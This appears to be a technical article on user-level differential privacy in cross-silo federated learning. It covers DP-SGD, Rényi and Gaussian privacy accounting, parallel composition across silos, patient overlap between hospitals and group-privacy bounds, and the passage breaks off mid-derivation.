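# User-level differential privacy in cross-silo federated learning: how guarantees given by separate silos combine

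## What does a silo promise when it trains with differential privacy, and to whom?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains on its own records and sends only changes to the model's parameters to a server, which combines them. Federated learning is called cross-silo when the parties are organisations such as hospitals, banks or schools, known as silos, that each hold records of many people, and cross-device when they are phones that each hold one person's data. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about one entry in its input. User-level differential privacy applies that limit to everything one person contributed. This is difficult to do in a cross-silo federation because one person may have several records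 at several silos, and each silo sees only its own.

Keeping data in its silo does not make it private, because model parameters and updates can reveal it (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021, *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*). An attacker may use the parameters and updates to reconstruct training examples (model inversion) or determine whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference).

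### One round, and who sees what

Five hospitals might want to train a model that predicts, from an admission record, whether the patient will be back within a month. At the start of each round, the server sends every hospital the current parameters. Each hospital runs some training steps on its own admissions and returns the change in the parameters. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to protect a user across such a federation, puts the usual number of silos at about 2 to 100, all participating in every round.

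Kato and colleagues use a common trust model. The server and the silos are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but may study whatever they receive. The silos use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol in which they add random masks that cancel in the sum, so the server sees only the total of their updates. Kato and colleagues assume that no parties collude and that outsiders see only the final model. They also assume that the silos have already linked their records, so that a patient has the same identifier in every hospital, which is a strong assumption for real hospitals.

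These assumptions affect what the server and the silos can learn during training, not what the final model reveals to the people who receive it. The protection that rests on them can be weak. With only two silos, for instance, each can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's.

Lowy and Razaviyayn make a weaker assumption, that a patient trusts only her own hospital. Anything the hospital sends out must therefore already be private. They place this between two extremes. Under local differential privacy, the patient does not trust even her own hospital and randomizes her record before handing it over, which greatly reduces accuracy. Under central differential privacy, she trusts the server and all the silos, and the guarantee protects her only against people who see the finished model.

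### The definition and its units of cost

Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set Z of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Z] + δ.

With ε = 1, adding or removing one admission can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the slack δ. An algorithm that published each record outright with probability δ would meet the definition, so δ should be well below one over the number of records. A common choice is 10⁻⁵.

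What a silo promises depends largely on which datasets count as neighbours, and papers define this differently even for single records. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) defines neighbouring datasets by deleting a record, while *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaces one record with another. Replacement combines a deletion and an addition, so it can change a sum by twice as much, and the same ε therefore gives a slightly different guarantee under each definition.

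How far one record can move a result is the result's sensitivity, Δ. The Gaussian mechanism hides that movement under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σΔ, where σ is the noise multiplier. In the worst case an observer has to tell apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie 1/σ standard deviations apart. Rényi differential privacy measures the gap with the Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1:

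D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

A mechanism is (α, ρ)-Rényi private if this divergence is at most ρ for all neighbours. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence is α times the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance. One Gaussian release therefore has ρ = α/(2σ²).

The attraction of this measure is that costs add. T releases cost Tα/(2σ²), even if each depends on the results of the ones before. At the end one converts back, for a chosen δ, with the formula that Kato and colleagues use:

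ε = ρ + log((α − 1)/α) − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1),

and takes whichever α gives the smallest ε. A hundred releases with σ = 10 cost ρ = α/2. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the best order is about 5.4, and ε comes to 4.73.

### DP-SGD

Hospitals want to train a model, though, not publish sums. The usual tool is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, in the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It is still the standard framework according to Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut (2026), in *DP-MacAdam*. Each training step, in the version of Bu and colleagues, runs as follows:

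1. Put each record into the batch independently with probability q (Poisson sampling).
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, the direction in which that record would push the parameters.
3. Clip it: if the gradient is longer than a bound R, scale it down to length R.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σR to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters accordingly.

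After the clipping in step 3, one record can shift the sum by at most R, so R is the sensitivity and step 4 is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism. Plain deep learning often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately because the privacy proof depends on bounding the influence of a single record. Tasnim and colleagues identify the need to tune R as the method's main practical limitation.

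The sampling in step 1 also helps. A record that is not in the batch leaks nothing in that step. Nobody outside the hospital learns which records were in the batch, so an attacker must always allow for the possibility that a given record was left out.

The clipping limits each admission's contribution to R, so a patient with four admissions in the same batch can move the sum by up to 4R, even though the hospital scaled the noise to R.

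### A calculator: Gaussian differential privacy

Tracking DP-SGD in Rényi terms takes software. For seeing what depends on what, a second measure is handier: Gaussian differential privacy, from Dong, Roth and Su's *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). It has one parameter, μ. A mechanism has the guarantee μ if telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution of unit variance has its centre at 0 or at μ. One Gaussian release has μ = 1/σ exactly, and several combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. To get back to ε and δ, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

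δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The hundred releases with σ = 10 have μ = 1, which gives ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Rényi accounting gave ε = 4.73 for the same mechanism and noise, because the conversion from Rényi differential privacy to (ε, δ) is not tight. Two silos can therefore report different values of ε for identical training.

Three numbers fix the guarantee of DP-SGD, as *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) sets out: the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps T. Bu and colleagues derive from them the estimate

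μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In the formula, the term e^(1/σ²) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the two bell curves of a single step, a measure of how far apart they are. Sampling multiplies it by q², since the record is in the batch only a fraction q of the time. The results for the T steps are added, and the square root returns the total to the scale of μ. The formula relies on a central limit theorem, which says that many small privacy losses together behave approximately like one Gaussian loss, whatever the shape of each.

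Suppose one of the five hospitals has 20,000 admissions, samples them at q = 0.01 (about 200 per batch), uses σ = 1 and trains for 1,000 steps, or ten passes over its data. Then μ ≈ 0.41, and ε ≈ 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who knows everything except whether one particular admission was in the data, and who starts from even odds, can guess correctly at most about 58% of the time.

Twice as many steps raise μ by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many admissions at the same batch size halve it, which is why large silos get privacy cheaply. Noise behaves less evenly. The factor √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is 0.53 at σ = 2, 1.31 at σ = 1 and 7.32 at σ = 0.5, so savings on noise below σ = 1 become expensive fast. Bu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits (60,000 images, q = 256/60,000, δ = 10⁻⁵) and got this trade:

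| σ | Passes over the data | μ | ε from μ | ε from the older moments accountant | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 95.0% |
| 1.1 | 60 | 0.57 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 96.6% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 1.13 | 5.07 | 7.10 | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.78 | 31.12 | 32.40 | 98.0% |

The moments accountant, which the 2016 paper used to track privacy loss, is closely related to the Rényi method. Its values are higher partly because its bounds are loose, but that isn't a reason to discard it. The estimate of μ becomes exact only as the number of steps T grows without limit while q√T stays fixed, and for finite T it can be below the true loss. A hospital can use μ to compare designs, but it should take any ε it puts in a contract from an accountant that computes upper bounds.

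### Record, user, silo

The guarantee described so far protects one admission. What the inequality protects depends on the definition of "neighbour", and the literature on federated learning uses three definitions. The last column uses the example of a patient with one record at hospital A, four at B and two at C.

| Unit | Neighbouring databases differ in | What this covers for the patient |
|---|---|---|
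| Record | one record in one silo | any one of her seven records, singly |
| User | all records of one person, in every silo | all seven together |
| Silo | the entire dataset of one silo | her records at A, or at B, or at C, but not at two of them |

Differential privacy in federated learning first protected whole silos, which is the right choice when each silo is one person's phone. Hiding whether the phone took part then hides everything the person contributed. Papers in that tradition therefore call this user-level privacy, which is confusing when the "user" is a hospital.

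Hiding a whole silo's participation suits hospitals poorly, and Liu and colleagues give several reasons. With few silos, hiding one takes a lot of noise. If five hospitals train together, for example, the model can depend only slightly on any fifth of the data. All silos take part in every round, so sampling them can't strengthen the guarantee. Silos in different jurisdictions may need different levels of protection, but the usual methods set one level for all. Finally, the patients are the ones who need protecting, since a hospital's participation is hardly a secret and the law may even require the hospital to disclose it.

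Silo-level differential privacy doesn't protect every patient either. It protects a patient who has only visited hospital A, since hiding A's whole dataset hides her records too. *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient for whom it fails, who visits different hospitals for different ailments. Removing her from the federation changes the datasets of A, B and C at once. Databases that differ in three silos are not neighbours under the silo-level definition, so it doesn't directly bound how well an observer can tell them apart. The pattern that makes her recognisable may appear only when the federation combines her three histories. Record-level privacy fails her for a similar reason, since it hides each record but may still leave her data as a whole detectable.

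So the definition has to ignore the boundaries between silos. Let D be the union of all the silos' datasets, with every record tagged by the person it describes. D and D′ are neighbours if they differ only in one person's records. That person may have any number of records, in any number of silos. A training procedure has (ε, δ) user-level differential privacy if it satisfies the inequality above for all neighbouring D and D′. Kato and colleagues and Marathe and colleagues give nearly the same definition, though the latter call it subject-level privacy. Group privacy, by contrast, fixes a number k in advance and protects any k records, whoever they belong to.

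### What silos promise in practice

Much of the work on private cross-silo training aims for a more modest guarantee, which Liu and colleagues call silo-specific sample-level differential privacy. Each silo i picks its own (εᵢ, δᵢ), and its final model must satisfy that guarantee with respect to the records in its own dataset. To meet it, the silo runs DP-SGD with enough noise to spread its privacy budget over all the rounds, and sends out updates that are already noisy.

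Lowy and Razaviyayn's version, inter-silo record-level differential privacy, applies to the messages a silo sends instead of to models. The full transcript of those messages must satisfy the differential privacy inequality for any two datasets the silo might hold that differ in one record, "for any fixed settings of other silos' messages and data".

Differential privacy survives post-processing, meaning that anything computed from a private output without going back to the data keeps that output's guarantee. The hospital's promise therefore holds against the server, the other hospitals and whoever gets the model, and it needs no secure aggregation. The hospital loses no more privacy by joining the federation than by running DP-SGD alone. It may also gain accuracy, because the hospitals' noise is independent and partly averages out. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on recordings of passing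 vehicles, each silo did better training alone when no silo added noise, but federated training could do better once every silo added it.

Training without a trusted server also reduces accuracy. For convex losses, with N silos that each hold n records from the same distribution, Lowy and Razaviyayn show that the part of the error due to privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/(n√N), up to logarithmic factors. If a trusted intermediary shuffles the silos' messages before the server sees them, it shrinks as 1/(nN). With 25 hospitals, the two rates differ by a factor of five. Gao, Lowy and Zhou (2024), in *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited*, later achieved the optimal rate even for silos whose data come from different distributions, and with fewer rounds of communication.

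Formally, a silo's guarantee applies to a record. It also applies to a patient if she has exactly one record in the whole federation. Liu and colleagues assume that this is true of everyone, and give the example of students who each attend exactly one school. Under that assumption, by parallel composition, the privacy loss for a record in the combined dataset is at most the largest of the silos' losses.

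They acknowledge two cases that they leave out. In the first, a student re-enrols at the same school for another degree and so has two records in one silo. The school can see this and may handle it with group privacy or some other method. In the second, a person has credit cards from several banks. They call this case more intricate because the person's total protection depends on which silos hold her records and on the privacy target each silo has set. The banks could compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic way to find common entries, but that would itself reduce privacy somewhat.

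The phrase about fixed settings limits what the guarantee covers. Lowy and Razaviyayn vary one record in one silo and hold everything else fixed. Removing a patient who has records at three hospitals changes the messages from B and C as well as those from A. Each hospital's guarantee still holds, but we do not yet have a combined guarantee for the patient.

Later work has often kept the assumption that no one contributes records to more than one silo. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, let each patient choose their own ε but still make this assumption "for simplicity".

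### How many people are in several silos?

Many people have records at more than one hospital, and even more have records at more than one bank. Warren, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Improving data sharing between acute hospitals in England*, followed 21,286,873 adults through 152 National Health Service hospital trusts over the year from April 2017. Of these, 3,931,255 (18.5%) attended two or more trusts. The share was 25.0% among patients with at least two encounters, the only ones who could have attended more than one trust. An October 2026 review by Schneider, Luintel and colleagues (2026), *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, relies on this study but gives the figure as a quarter of patients, without mentioning that it covers only those with at least two encounters.

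The overlap is also very uneven. More than half of the patients seen at several trusts were shared by just 20 pairs of trusts, most of them neighbours. The two trusts in Bristol alone had 180,746 patients in common. A federation of hospitals in one city therefore has far more overlap than one that picks a hospital from each region.

Overlap in American data is similar over a long period and lower over a short one. Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap*, matched patients across 61 data sources of PCORnet, a research network of health systems and insurers. Of about 139 million people, 82.1% were in one source, 14.7% in two, 2.6% in three and 0.6% in four or more, so over four million had records in at least three. Among patients with a visit in 2018 or 2019, 90.5% were in a single source. Some of the overlap is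 between a hospital and the insurer that paid it, which matters only to federations that include both.

Banks usually have customers in common. In Ireland, 66% of 1,511 adults surveyed had more than one financial provider, according to the Department of Finance's *Minister Donohoe Publishes Consumer Sentiment Banking Survey 2025* (2025).

The share of people who appear in several silos also understates the overlap in training data, because training runs on records and people with many records are the most likely to have them in several places. *Patients Who Use Multiple EDs*, a study of 282,903 emergency patients, found that 45% of those with at least four visits in a year had used more than one department, as had 63% of those with at least eight. Nearly one in four visits came from a patient who had also been to another department. *Super fragmented* reports that over a fifth of the heaviest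 users of American inpatient care went to three or more hospitals within a year. The assumption of one record per person fails most badly for patients with divided care, who in that study were more often uninsured and more often homeless at some point in the year.

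## Why is the federation's record-level guarantee that of its weakest silo?

When fifty hospitals train a model together, each has its own privacy loss. A record at one hospital can influence only what that hospital computes from its data, so the losses do not add up for a single record. If they did, no large federation could give a strong guarantee.

This follows from parallel composition, the rule that mechanisms run on disjoint databases have a joint privacy loss equal to the largest of their separate losses. McSherry (2010) stated the rule in *Privacy Integrated Queries* for PINQ, a query system he first described in 2009 that tracks an analyst's privacy budget. An analyst who wants a noisy count for each of fifty regions uses only the budget for one count, because each record belongs to one region.

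The proof for Rényi differential privacy is short if each silo trains once, alone, and publishes the result. Let D and D′ differ in one record, which is in silo j. The silos draw their noise independently, so the distribution of the joint output is a product with one factor P_s per silo. Rényi divergence adds up over such products:

D_α(joint‖joint′) = Σ_s D_α(P_s‖P′_s) = D_α(P_j‖P′_j) ≤ ρ_j.

Every other silo has the same data in D and D′, so its term is zero. The changed record could be in any silo, so the guarantee for all records is max_s ρ_s.

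Kato and colleagues use this rule as the first step in their privacy proof for ULDP-GROUP-k, their group-privacy method. They cite parallel composition as a known property of Rényi differential privacy (RDP), note that the silos' databases are disjoint, and conclude that the model after T rounds satisfies (α, max_s ρ_s)-RDP. The conclusion is correct, but it needs one more argument because, after the first round, each silo trains from a shared model that depends on the other silos' data.

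### Many rounds on a shared model

In the second round, every hospital starts from a model that contains hospital A's first update. Hospital B's gradients depend on that starting point, so B's second update has a different distribution under D than under D′, even though B's own data are the same. The terms that were zero above are therefore no longer zero.

*Featherweight PINQ* (Ebadi and Sands, 2016) pointed out the same gap in the informal case for PINQ, whose "parallel" queries can be adaptive: a query on one part of the data may depend on the answer from another part. The paper's formal proof leaves out such queries because nobody seemed to use them in practice, but federated training uses them in every round after the first. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) also remarks that the adaptive parallel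 case hardly appears in the literature, and proves general theorems that cover it.

For a federation one can close the gap by conditioning on the transcript. Let h_t be everything that all silos sent before round t, and y_{t,s} the message of silo s in round t. The probability density of the whole transcript is then

∏_t ∏_s p_s(y_{t,s} | h_t, D_s).

Now compare D with D′. Once h_t is fixed, a silo other than j starts from the same model and has the same data in both cases, so its factor is the same and cancels. What remains of the ratio is

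∏_t p_j(y_{t,j} | h_t, D_j) / p_j(y_{t,j} | h_t, D′_j).

The Rényi divergence depends on the expected α-th power of this ratio, taken under D′. For any h_T, the last round's factor contributes at most e^((α−1)ρ_{T,j}), where ρ_{t,j} is silo j's loss in round t. This bound is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation, and the same step applies to each earlier round in turn. The total divergence is therefore at most ρ_{1,j} + … + ρ_{T,j}, which is silo j's own loss ρ_j. B's second update does carry information about A's record, but only information that A had already released and included in its own loss.

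The bound holds for every possible h_t, including one that a dishonest silo has arranged. Hospital B might send an update designed to make one patient's gradient at A as large as possible, but A would still clip it to R. The guarantee for A's records therefore holds even if the other hospitals break the protocol or add no noise, though a hospital that adds no noise loses the guarantee for its own records.

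The proof assumes that each silo fixes its per-round privacy losses ρ_{t,j} before training. If a hospital instead lowers its noise whenever accuracy stalls, its losses depend on the transcript, and it needs a limit on their running total.

Privacy losses should be added over the rounds within each silo before taking the maximum across silos. Suppose hospital A uses its records only in odd rounds and hospital B only in even rounds, and each has a total privacy loss of ε. Taking the maximum in each round and then adding would give the federation a loss of 2ε, although no record's loss exceeds ε.

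### Three hospitals

In this example, three hospitals have 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 admissions. Each runs 100,000 steps of DP-SGD with σ = 5 and an expected batch of 100, and δ is 10⁻⁵. The values of μ below are central-limit estimates from the formula of Bu and colleagues. The last column is calculated with Rényi accounting.

| Records | Sampling rate q | Passes over the data | μ | ε from μ | ε from Rényi accounting |
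|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.85 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 500 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 40,000 | 0.0025 | 250 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

The federation's ε is that of its smallest hospital, so its guarantee for every record is ε = 2.85. Kato and colleagues report the same ε for a single training run with σ = 5, a sampling rate of 0.01 and 100,000 steps, settings they chose as typical of DP-SGD. Adding two larger hospitals to that run does not increase ε for its records.

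The smallest hospital could halve its μ by halving its batch, or by raising σ to about 10. The federation's estimate would then drop to ε ≈ 1.2. Any further improvement would need changes at the middle hospital too.

A single figure for the federation can be misleading. The proof bounds each record's privacy loss by its own silo's ε, and the maximum is needed only when one number has to cover every record. The middle hospital could cut its noise to σ ≈ 2.6 and the largest to σ ≈ 1.4 without changing the federation's figure, but ε for the largest hospital's patients would rise from about 0.6 to about 2.6. Publishing ε for each silo would make this change visible.

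Here the silos differ only in their sampling rates, so the smallest silo has the largest ρ at every order α. If they also differ in σ, one silo may have the largest ρ at small orders and another at large ones. It is then better to convert each silo's ρ into ε and take the largest ε. The result is never larger than the ε obtained by converting the largest ρ at each order, and it can be smaller because each silo gets its own best α. Protecting groups of records still requires the ρ's themselves, so the theorem of Kato and colleagues takes the maximum over the ρ's.

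### What "disjoint" means

No record may appear in more than one silo's database, but the same person may. A patient can have one admission at A and a different one at B, though the guarantee still covers each admission separately, not the two together.

Copied records do violate this condition. If A sends a laboratory result to B and both hospitals train on it, removing that result from the federation's data changes both databases. The ratio above then keeps both silos' factors, and the loss is ρ_A + ρ_B. If the copies are in the two smaller hospitals of the example, μ is √(0.64² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.71, and ε rises from 2.6 to about 3.0. The increase is small because the second hospital has a much smaller loss. With two equally weak hospitals, μ would grow by a factor of 1.4.

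In an example from Guerra-Balboa and colleagues, each ambulance in a region works with at most three of k hospitals, and every hospital publishes a noisy count of the ambulances available to it. If each count is ε-differentially private, the combined guarantee is 3ε, because one ambulance affects at most three counts. The maximum rule would wrongly give ε, and adding up all the hospitals would give kε.

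The theorem holds again if the two copies are counted as separate records, but it then protects the copy at A only on the assumption that the copy at B stays in the training data. That is of little use to a patient who wants to hide the result.

The hospitals can instead remove duplicates before they train, but a poorly chosen rule can turn a change of one record into a change of thousands. Suppose they keep each shared record at whichever hospital has fewer records, and at A if there is a tie. If A and B are the same size, one new admission at A makes A the larger hospital, and every shared record moves to B. The standard partition in Guerra-Balboa and colleagues avoids this by assigning each record based only on its own contents. Keeping each record at the hospital that created it works the same way, provided the record names that hospital.

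### Adding, removing or replacing a record

McSherry measures the distance between two databases by counting the records that are in one but not the other, so neighbouring databases differ by one added or removed record. If neighbours are instead defined by replacing one record with another, the maximum rule can fail completely.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show this with mechanisms that publish only the exact number of records in their part of the data. Replacing a record never changes the size of a database, so each mechanism taken alone is perfectly private, with ε = 0. But in the combined data, a record at A may be replaced by one at B, which lowers A's count by one and raises B's by one. Anyone who compares the published counts can then tell the two databases apart with certainty, so no finite ε describes the joint release.

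This can happen in a real federation. Servers often weight each silo's update by its number of records, and a hospital that announces a sampling rate of 100/n reveals n. The hospitals may treat these numbers as public under the replacement definition, as long as each record stays at the same hospital, but under the add/remove definition the counts need protection too. A hospital can avoid the problem by fixing its weight and sampling rate in advance from a rough estimate of its size.

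The maximum rule still holds under replacement if the new record has to stay in the same silo. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues construct such a case by giving every record a fixed identifier that alone determines which part the record belongs to. The silo-specific guarantee of Liu and colleagues also fits this case, because it defines neighbours by replacement within one silo's dataset. This guarantee hides the contents of a hospital's record, but not which hospital holds it.

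If records may move between silos, the bound is the sum of the two largest losses. With ε of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the federation's bound would be 1.5. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove this for pure differential privacy (δ = 0). Their result requires each silo's mechanism to meet its replacement guarantee for changes anywhere in the joint database, a condition that the exact counts fail.

DP-SGD does better than this worst case. Moving a record from the smallest hospital to the middle one removes one clipped gradient from the first and adds one to the second, so μ is again about 0.71. Replacing a record inside the smallest hospital can shift its sum by 2R, which makes μ about 1.3. So under the replacement definition, too, μ is largest for a change inside the weakest silo, as long as the sampling rates and weights don't reveal the record counts.

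Kato and colleagues require only that neighbouring databases differ "in at most one record", which could mean either adding or removing a record or replacing one. Their use of parallel composition is sound if it means adding or removing a record.

### The other silos as attackers

In a federation of hospitals, the most likely observers of one hospital's updates are the other hospitals. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines privacy against such observers. Its example is a group of hospitals in different countries that jointly build a COVID-19 model.

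Their measure, f-differential privacy, generalizes Gaussian differential privacy. When an attacker tries to decide whether a certain record was in the data, the function f gives a lower limit on the rate of misses for each rate of false alarms. In the Gaussian case, a single number, μ, determines f.

Zheng and colleagues assume no trusted server. Each silo runs DP-SGD and sends its noisy model to the server, which returns a model that may be adapted to the recipient. Weak federated f-differential privacy limits what one silo can learn about a record in another from the models it receives. The strong version limits what all the other silos can learn by pooling the models they receive. For m silos, Zheng and colleagues prove a weak guarantee of μ_max, the largest μ of any silo, and a strong guarantee of √(m−1)·μ_max.

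The weak guarantee is the same as the weakest-silo rule. The factor √(m−1) in the strong guarantee is hard to justify, because it comes from a proof step that treats the models returned to the m−1 attackers as independent noisy observations of the victim's data. They aren't independent, since the server computes all of them from the same messages. With plain averaging, every silo gets the same model back, and 99 copies reveal no more than one. Zheng and colleagues note in an earlier lemma that a silo's privacy loss is fixed once it has sent its model. The transcript argument lets the attackers see every message, so it gives μ_max for collusion as well.

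The difference is large in their experiments. They divided MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits among 100 silos and trained with σ = 1 until the average test accuracy reached 90%, compared with 98.7% without noise. This took 93 rounds and gave μ_max = 2.71. The strong guarantee as stated would be about 27, which is practically no protection. Even 2.71 is high, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the silos' small size. Each had only 600 images, so a batch of 16 was a large share of its data, and training also needed more steps than it would have on pooled data.

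Collusion does matter if the silos rely on each other's noise for privacy. Suppose the three hospitals combine their updates after every step, with the same clipping bound and weight, and secure aggregation hides everything but the sum. The sum an outsider sees then contains all three hospitals' noise, and the estimated μ for a record at the smallest hospital falls from 0.64 to 0.37. A curious hospital can subtract its own contribution, which leaves the noise of two hospitals and a μ of 0.45. If both larger hospitals pool what they know and subtract their contributions, only the smallest hospital's noise is left and μ returns to 0.64. Kato and colleagues assume that nobody colludes, but their bound doesn't use this reduction in μ. The reduction would be hard to calculate for their method because each silo takes many steps between rounds, and the noise from early steps affects the gradients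 of later ones before the server adds up the updates.

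## How much more does it cost to protect k records than one?

A guarantee that covers each hospital admission singly also gives weaker protection to all eight admissions of one patient, because a mechanism whose output distribution changes little with one record can change only a limited amount with eight. The calculated strength of this protection, called group privacy, depends on both the mechanism and the formula used. For the same training run, valid formulas give ε values for 32 records from about 300 to over 3,000.

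For now the whole run counts as one mechanism, and the k records appear or disappear together. Which silos hold them doesn't matter yet.

### One record at a time

Remove the k records from D one after another. This gives a chain of databases D₀ = D, D₁, …, D_k = D′, each a neighbour of the next. Fix a set Z of outputs and let pᵢ be the probability that M(Dᵢ) falls in Z. By the record-level guarantee,

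p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ and p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ.

Putting one into the other gives p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ. After k links,

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

So ε grows k-fold, while δ grows exponentially with k because each link multiplies the δ of every later link by e^ε. None of the k terms in the bracket is larger than e^((k−1)ε), so an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record implies a (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ) guarantee for k records. Kato and colleagues quote the rule in this form.

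With ε = 1 and k = 8, the rule multiplies δ by about 8,800. A reasonable δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.088, which would allow a mechanism to expose the patient's whole history almost 9% of the time.

Part of that growth comes from rounding up. The bracket is a geometric series with the exact sum (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), about 1,734 here. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact sum. A common textbook version, k·e^(kε)·δ, is looser still and gives about 23,800. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) notes that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k in that version. It also corrects several places where the original text omitted k.

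This factor is easy to overlook. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, suggests training with ε/b and δ/b to protect groups of b records. A hospital that wants ε = 8 for groups of eight records would then train with ε = 1 and an eighth of its target δ. By the exact sum, the group's δ could be 1,734/8 ≈ 217 times the target. Dividing δ by b is nearly right only when the group's ε is small.

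A hospital that wants δ = 10⁻⁵ for the group therefore has to start from a much smaller δ for one record. A smaller δ means a larger ε for the same run, which in turn requires an even smaller δ, but the two eventually converge. For an exactly Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.64 and k = 8, they converge to ε ≈ 6.8 and δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁶ for one record. This gives ε ≈ 54 for the group, whereas the true value is 34. The conversion uses a single point on the curve of ε against δ, and that point must be far out in the tail, where software starts to fail.

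### The Rényi rule, and a misprint

Rényi accounting avoids this problem by converting to ε and δ only at the end. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives the group rule. If a mechanism is (α, ρ)-Rényi private for one record and α ≥ 2^(c+1), it is (α/2^c, 3^c·ρ)-Rényi private for groups of 2^c records.

The proof for two records goes through the database in between. Let P, R and Q be the output distributions with both records, with one and with none. Rényi divergence does not obey the ordinary triangle inequality, but it obeys a weaker one in which the order drops:

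D_(α/2)(P‖Q) ≤ (α − 1)/(α − 2) · D_α(P‖R) + D_(α−1)(R‖Q).

Both divergences on the right are at most ρ. For α ≥ 4 the fraction is at most 1.5, so the total is at most 2.5ρ, which Mironov rounds up to 3ρ. Repeating the argument with pairs treated as single records covers groups of four, then eight. Each doubling of the group halves the order and triples the bound. For a group of k = 2^c records, the bound is therefore 3^c·ρ, or about k^1.58·ρ, which grows faster than the group. Jiang and colleagues point out that a group of 33 has to use the bound for 64.

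Kato and colleagues restate this rule with k in place of c, so for groups of k records and α ≥ 2^(k+1), the guarantee becomes (α/2^k, 3^k·ρ). The printed statement is true, since a group of 32 is no larger than a group of 2³², but it is useless because for 32 records it would require an order of at least 8.6 billion and multiply the loss by about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. The numbers in the same paper are far too small for that, so they must have been calculated with the exponent c = 5 and the factor 3⁵ = 243.

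Those numbers come from a test by Kato and colleagues of how quickly group privacy deteriorates. They took the run from the last section (σ = 5, q = 0.01, 100,000 steps) and converted its record-level ε of 2.85 into a group-level ε for groups of up to 64 records. They report an ε of 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64. They also tried the (ε, δ) rule, searching for the best starting δ, and the two methods' results differed by a factor of roughly three at most. The search became numerically unstable for large groups, so they used the Rényi rule in their experiments.

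Neither 2,100 nor 11,400 follows from the rule if one respects its condition on α. For whole-number orders, the Rényi loss of T sampled Gaussian steps is

ρ(α) = T/(α − 1) · log Σⱼ C(α, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(α−j) · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)),

with j running from 0 to α. At α = 8 this is 1.64 for the whole run, which converts to the reported ε of 2.85. For 32 records the condition requires α ≥ 64. There ρ is 13.4, and 243 times that, plus about 10 for the conversion to ε, makes 3,270. Higher orders only make it worse. For 64 records the lowest permitted order is 128, and the result is 20,100.

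If the search instead admits any order for which α/2^c is above 1, the rule gives about 1,880 and 10,450, roughly a tenth below the reported values. This suggests that the reported calculation ignored the condition. The proof needs the condition because, if the final order is 1.1, the fraction in the triangle inequality is 6, and a factor of 3 is too small. The reported numbers are still safe because the true loss is much lower than any of these figures.

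### How much of this is looseness?

Much of the increase in ε comes from using a factor of 3 for every doubling, when the exact factor is at most 2.5. The fraction in the triangle inequality gets closer to 1 as α grows, so most doublings need a factor only slightly above 2. For 32 records and α = 64, the five exact factors are 2.02, 2.03, 2.07, 2.17 and 2.5. Their product is 46, compared with 3⁵ = 243, and using it reduces ε from 3,270 to about 630.

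Going up by one record at a time does better than doubling. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, study mechanisms whose Rényi divergence is at most rα at every order α, for some constant r. The Gaussian mechanism is one, with r = 1/(2σ²). They prove that k records then cost k²r. Their triangle inequality is

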